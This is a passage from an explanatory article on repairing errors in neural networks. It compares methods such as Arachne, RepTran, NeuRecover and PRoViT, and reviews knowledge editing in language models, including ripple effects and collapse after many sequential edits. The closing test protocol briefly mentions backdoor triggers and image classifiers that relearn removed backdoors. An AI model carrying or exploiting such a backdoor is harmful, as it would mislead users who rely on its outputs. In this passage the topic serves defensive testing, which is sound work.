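| 472 | 0.914 | 0.908 | 0.141 |
| 944 | 0.909 | 0.921 | 0.254 |

When 472 or more weights were changed, Arachne's measures did about as well as RepTran's. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher in only one of eight comparisons across both datasets and all four sizes. Most of RepTran's advantage over the original Arachne therefore came from changing more weights. Much of the damage doesn't show in the harmonic mean, though, because in the first problem one percentage point of the repair rate is a fifth of a picture, while one point of the break rate is 91 pictures.

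Changing 472 randomly chosen weights did far worse, correcting only 8.3% of the targeted errors on average. A random 30% of a language model's components had often done about as well as a deliberately selected 30%, so the choice of what to change seems to matter more when the patch is very small.

RepTran's ranking and Arachne's measures mostly picked different weights. The median overlap was 0.13, which for two lists of 472 would mean about 109 weights in common. Two largely different sets of weights can correct about the same number of errors, so neither set can be the only location of the fault.

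### Fine-tuning the same module

Ishimoto and colleagues also applied three versions of PRoViT, the provable repair method for vision transformers, to the same feed-forward module. One uses only the linear program, one uses only fine-tuning, and one fine-tunes briefly before solving the program. The table shows the average differences from RepTran in relative terms, so a break rate 20% higher means 1.2% instead of 1.0%:

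| Version of PRoViT | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 1% higher | 22% higher | 90% longer |
| Fine-tuning | 10% higher | 20% higher | 84% shorter |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | 5% higher | 20% lower | 51% longer |

The linear program alone ran out of time on five of the nine Tiny-ImageNet problems, and the averages leave those out.

The fine-tuning version trains the module until it corrects all of the targeted errors in the repair set, which never numbered more than 56. Ishimoto and colleagues say that it is fast because it overfits these few pictures. But its repair rate on held-out pictures was higher than RepTran's in 15 of the 18 problems, which overfitting would not normally produce, so the criticism can apply only to the previously correct answers that fine-tuning broke.

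Even there, the evidence against fine-tuning is weak. Its break rate was lower than RepTran's in ten problems, and its average is higher largely because of one problem in which it broke more than three times as many answers as RepTran. Fine-tuning beat RepTran on both rates in eight problems, while the reverse never happened. For this network, ordinary gradient training of one module seems at least as good as a search over selected weights.

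The combined version had a lower average break rate than RepTran, but Ishimoto and colleagues found that it broke many more pictures that no other method broke. This count included only pictures that broke in all five runs. A search that uses random numbers may break different pictures each time, and most of those would not count. The comparison may therefore favour RepTran. It also suggests that some of the errors RepTran introduces depend on chance, so repeating the repair would move them to other pictures.

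### Using the training history

A programmer who finds a regression can search the project's history for the change that caused it. *NeuRecover* (Tokui, Tokumoto et al., 2022) applies a similar idea to training. It compares the finished network with the version from one training pass earlier to find the pictures that went from right to wrong (regressed) and from wrong to right (improved). From the weights that changed most during that pass, it selects those with both a large gradient and a large contribution to the next layer on the regressed pictures, leaving out any that also rank high on both measures for the improved ones. It then searches for new values for the selected weights with particle swarm optimization. As positive inputs, it uses the correctly classified pictures with the highest loss, because these are the closest to becoming wrong.

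Tokui and colleagues compared NeuRecover with their own implementation of the early version of Arachne. They also retrained networks from the start on the original data plus pictures from the repair set. One experiment targeted the confusion of cats with dogs in CIFAR-10. Because they report the change in accuracy as well as both rates, the number of other errors corrected follows from the formula above. For one of their networks, the approximate counts are:

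| | Misclassified cats corrected, of 339 | Other errors corrected | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 16 | 57 | 40 | +33 |
| Arachne | 113 | 89 | 301 | −100 |
| Retraining | 59 | 464 | 400 | +123 |

Retraining gave the largest net gain, but it turned ten times as many correct answers into errors as NeuRecover did. NeuRecover also corrected far fewer pictures of cats. Arachne corrected the most pictures of cats, but most of its new errors were on pictures of dogs. The new errors after retraining were spread over many categories, and retraining often corrected some pictures in a category while making others wrong, which Tokui and colleagues call a shuffling effect.

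They argue that such shuffling is a problem even when accuracy rises, because engineers working on a safety-critical system may have to examine each new failure and explain why it is acceptable. For general improvement, though, retraining was better. It raised accuracy in all nine comparisons that did not target a particular confusion, while NeuRecover lowered it in seven. The original networks had trained for only ten passes, so they had much to gain from more data.

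### Can a repair avoid regressions altogether?

Nakagawa and colleagues tested localized repair at Fujitsu on 10,186 pictures of cars in seven categories. Nobody had recorded the training history, so they used NeuRecoverLite, a simpler version of NeuRecover that selects weights with a strong effect on wrongly classified pictures but not on correctly classified ones. Half of the candidate repairs it starts with have the original weights. The correctly classified pictures used in the repair came from the training data, and in one setting a candidate scores zero if it misclassifies any of them.

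The researchers tried 66 settings, ten times each, and judged the results by two standards: overall accuracy should not fall, and no picture of the targeted kind that the network got right before the repair should become wrong. For partly hidden cars, the repair met only the accuracy standard. For front and back views, it met both but raised accuracy very little. Accuracy rose even less when these views were rare in training and became common later. When the researchers tried to prevent every regression in both the training and test data, the repair corrected at most one picture.

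The results without regressions may partly reflect luck, because they come from the settings that broke the fewest test pictures. The same settings might break some pictures in a new test set.

When Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of positive inputs from 500 to 1,000, regressions increased. The scoring formula includes α times the share of positive inputs that stay correct. With α at 6, one broken input lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012, in the smaller sample and by 0.006 in the larger one. Each regression therefore counted half as much, while the reward for a correction stayed the same.

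### Predicting which answers will break

Another approach is to predict which answers a repair might change. In *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues used Arachne to repair nine common confusions in three image classifiers. They then trained simple statistical models to predict which pictures were classified differently after the repair, using four properties of the original network's output: how evenly it spread probability across the categories, the gap between the top two categories, the probability of the correct category, and the loss.

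Correct answers tended to break when the network had been unsure of them, as one would expect if a patch shifts the scores slightly on many inputs. Errors that the network made with high confidence were hard to correct. The AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen picture that changed is ranked as more likely to change than one that did not, was 0.931 for predicting breaks and 0.768 for predicting repairs.

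The prediction would be less useful in practice than these figures make it look. The researchers balanced the data so that repair had broken the answers for half of the pictures. On average, their models found 91% of those pictures, and 85% of their warnings were right. If only 1% of correct answers broke, as is more typical, only about 5% of the same models' warnings would be right. They could still help an engineer decide which pictures to check first. The test pictures also came from the same nine repairs as the training pictures, so the result does not show that the models can predict the effects of a new repair.

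A follow-up, *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2024), used such predictions to choose among four repair methods on ten datasets. The chosen method met the developer's requirements in 16 of 24 cases, and using the predictions reduced the time taken by 16% on average.

### When other answers ought to change

A repair to an image model should normally leave correct answers alone, but correcting a fact in a language model requires some other answers to change too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the model should also name Prince as the brother's sibling and include the brother's job when asked what Prince's siblings do for a living. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the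 model should also list the brother when asked for the siblings of the label's founder. It should give the new brother when a question uses Prince's full name, too. It should still name the same mother and other siblings for Prince.

Cohen and colleagues tested ROME and two other editing methods on models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights. They counted only successful edits, and only questions the model could answer before the edit. Average accuracy on the six kinds of question was between 38% and 66%. The edited models did well on questions that used another name for the same person, but not on most of the other kinds.

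Some of the errors were ordinary regressions. After an edit, GPT-2 XL, one of the smaller models, correctly answered only 34% to 39% of questions about facts that concerned the same person or thing but should not have changed. It had answered all of these questions correctly before, so the edits broke more than 60% of the answers. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to another model, LLaMA, the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. It avoided answering in 45%, for example with "unknown", and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in 34.5%.

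Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than changing the weights. On LLaMA, it beat ROME by an average of 29 points. The model could then combine the new fact with facts it had learned in training. An edit to a language model often leaves many copies of the old fact behind, much as correcting `discount` in the shop program fixes every page that calls it but not a help page with "5%" typed into its text.

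People may also find it hard to predict which facts an edit will disturb. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes unwanted changes mainly to facts lying close together inside the model, and people do not always see such facts as related.

### What happens after many edits?

Earlier papers reported success rates of around 96% for single edits. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2025) reported an average of 38.5% for six methods tested on questions that a model had answered wrongly. Success rates ranged from 1.2% to 61.1% across the methods.

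Much of the difference came from how the older tests worked. They used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct earlier words, so a mistake in the first word cannot affect the rest. They also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon. It generated the target answer, "April 1st", but then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". In one comparison, letting the model finish its answers lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%.

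Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another. ROME and MEMIT ended with success rates of 0.2% or less, and the models could answer hardly any unrelated questions. A fine-tuning method did best, with an average of 40.5%. GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate module, did not disturb unrelated answers, but the model got only about 2% of the edited questions right. When Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to make just 100 edits, in five groups of 20, the first group's success rate fell sharply as they added the later groups.

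The number of edits alone does not explain the collapse. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, report that MEMIT and a newer method, AlphaEdit, fail after about 2,000 sequential edits, but 10,000 edits calculated together still work. MEMIT calculates each sequential edit without regard to the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues derive an update that gives exactly the same weights as calculating all the edits so far at once. In simplified form, it is:

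$$A_t = A_{t-1} + \lambda\,k_t k_t^{\top}$$

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \lambda\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}$$

As in ROME, *k* is the key for a fact and *v* is the value that the layer should return for it. The number λ sets how much the edits count. The matrix *A* starts with the keys of ordinary text and gains another key with each edit, so each new change depends on both ordinary text and all earlier edits. The term in brackets is the difference between *v* and the value the layer returns now.

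Liu and colleagues prove that with this update, the upper limit on the size of the weights does not grow with the number of edits, whereas it grows in proportion to that number for methods that ignore earlier edits. Keeping the weights small removes one cause of collapse, though it does not guarantee correct answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* that repeated edits also gradually disrupt the directions in which a weight matrix has its strongest effect, and that the model's general abilities decline along with them. Protecting these directions preserved much of the models' ability through as many as 20,000 edits.

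Collapse after a thousand edits is not inevitable, since other recent methods also preserve a model's abilities for much longer. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), three such methods largely kept a model's scores on five language tasks through 30,000 edits, while scores fell quickly with other methods. *HiEdit* (2026) reports scores close to the unedited model's on most tasks after 10,000 edits. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) includes mathematics and coding tests and rechecks the earliest edits after 10,000, with better results than older methods gave.

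Harder tests can still reveal problems much sooner. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured whether edited models used the new facts when following instructions. On one model, the paper's own method scored 67.3% after 20 edits but 59.2% after 40.

An edited model can also pass the usual tests but get worse in other ways. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) gave models passages that contradicted their stored knowledge and measured how strongly they preferred their own answers to those in the passages. After 1,000 edits by cautious low-rank fine-tuning, one model's score on a broad knowledge test was unchanged to four decimal places. But its preference varied 36% less from one unedited fact to another, which Anand interprets as a loss of the ability to judge which documents to believe. In three of the five combinations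 of model and method tested, scores on the knowledge test fell to the level of guessing while every edit still appeared successful.

### A test that separates removal from displacement

Suppose someone repairs the clothing classifier so that it stops labelling shirts as T-shirts. The test should start with shirts that neither training nor the repair used, and count only the label "shirt" as a success. Otherwise a shirt now mislabelled as a coat would look like a correction.

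The tester should then run every held-out picture that the network used to get right and count the breaks in each category, since the overall break rate can be small even when many T-shirt answers break. If none of *n* randomly chosen correct answers breaks, the true break rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 500 pictures, that is 0.6%, or up to 60 new errors in 10,000 correct answers. Fine-tuning the same part of the network on the same pictures gives a useful comparison, because almost any update changes some answers.

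Related inputs need a separate check, because a random sample may contain few of them. For the clothing classifier, these include T-shirts it recognized only by a small margin. For an edited fact, they are prompts about its consequences and about other facts on the same subject. For a backdoor, they are inputs containing other small patterns that might act as triggers. The tester should also compare properties that accuracy does not measure before and after the repair, such as fairness, resistance to tiny changes in the input or, in a language model, the ability to weigh evidence.

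Finally, the tester should train the repaired network a little further and see whether the old error returns faster than it appears in a network that never had it. Some image classifiers relearned their backdoors this way from very few examples. Fu and Li also warn of a circular repair problem, in which each new repair may undo an earlier one. The tester therefore has to rerun the tests for all earlier repairs after each new one.
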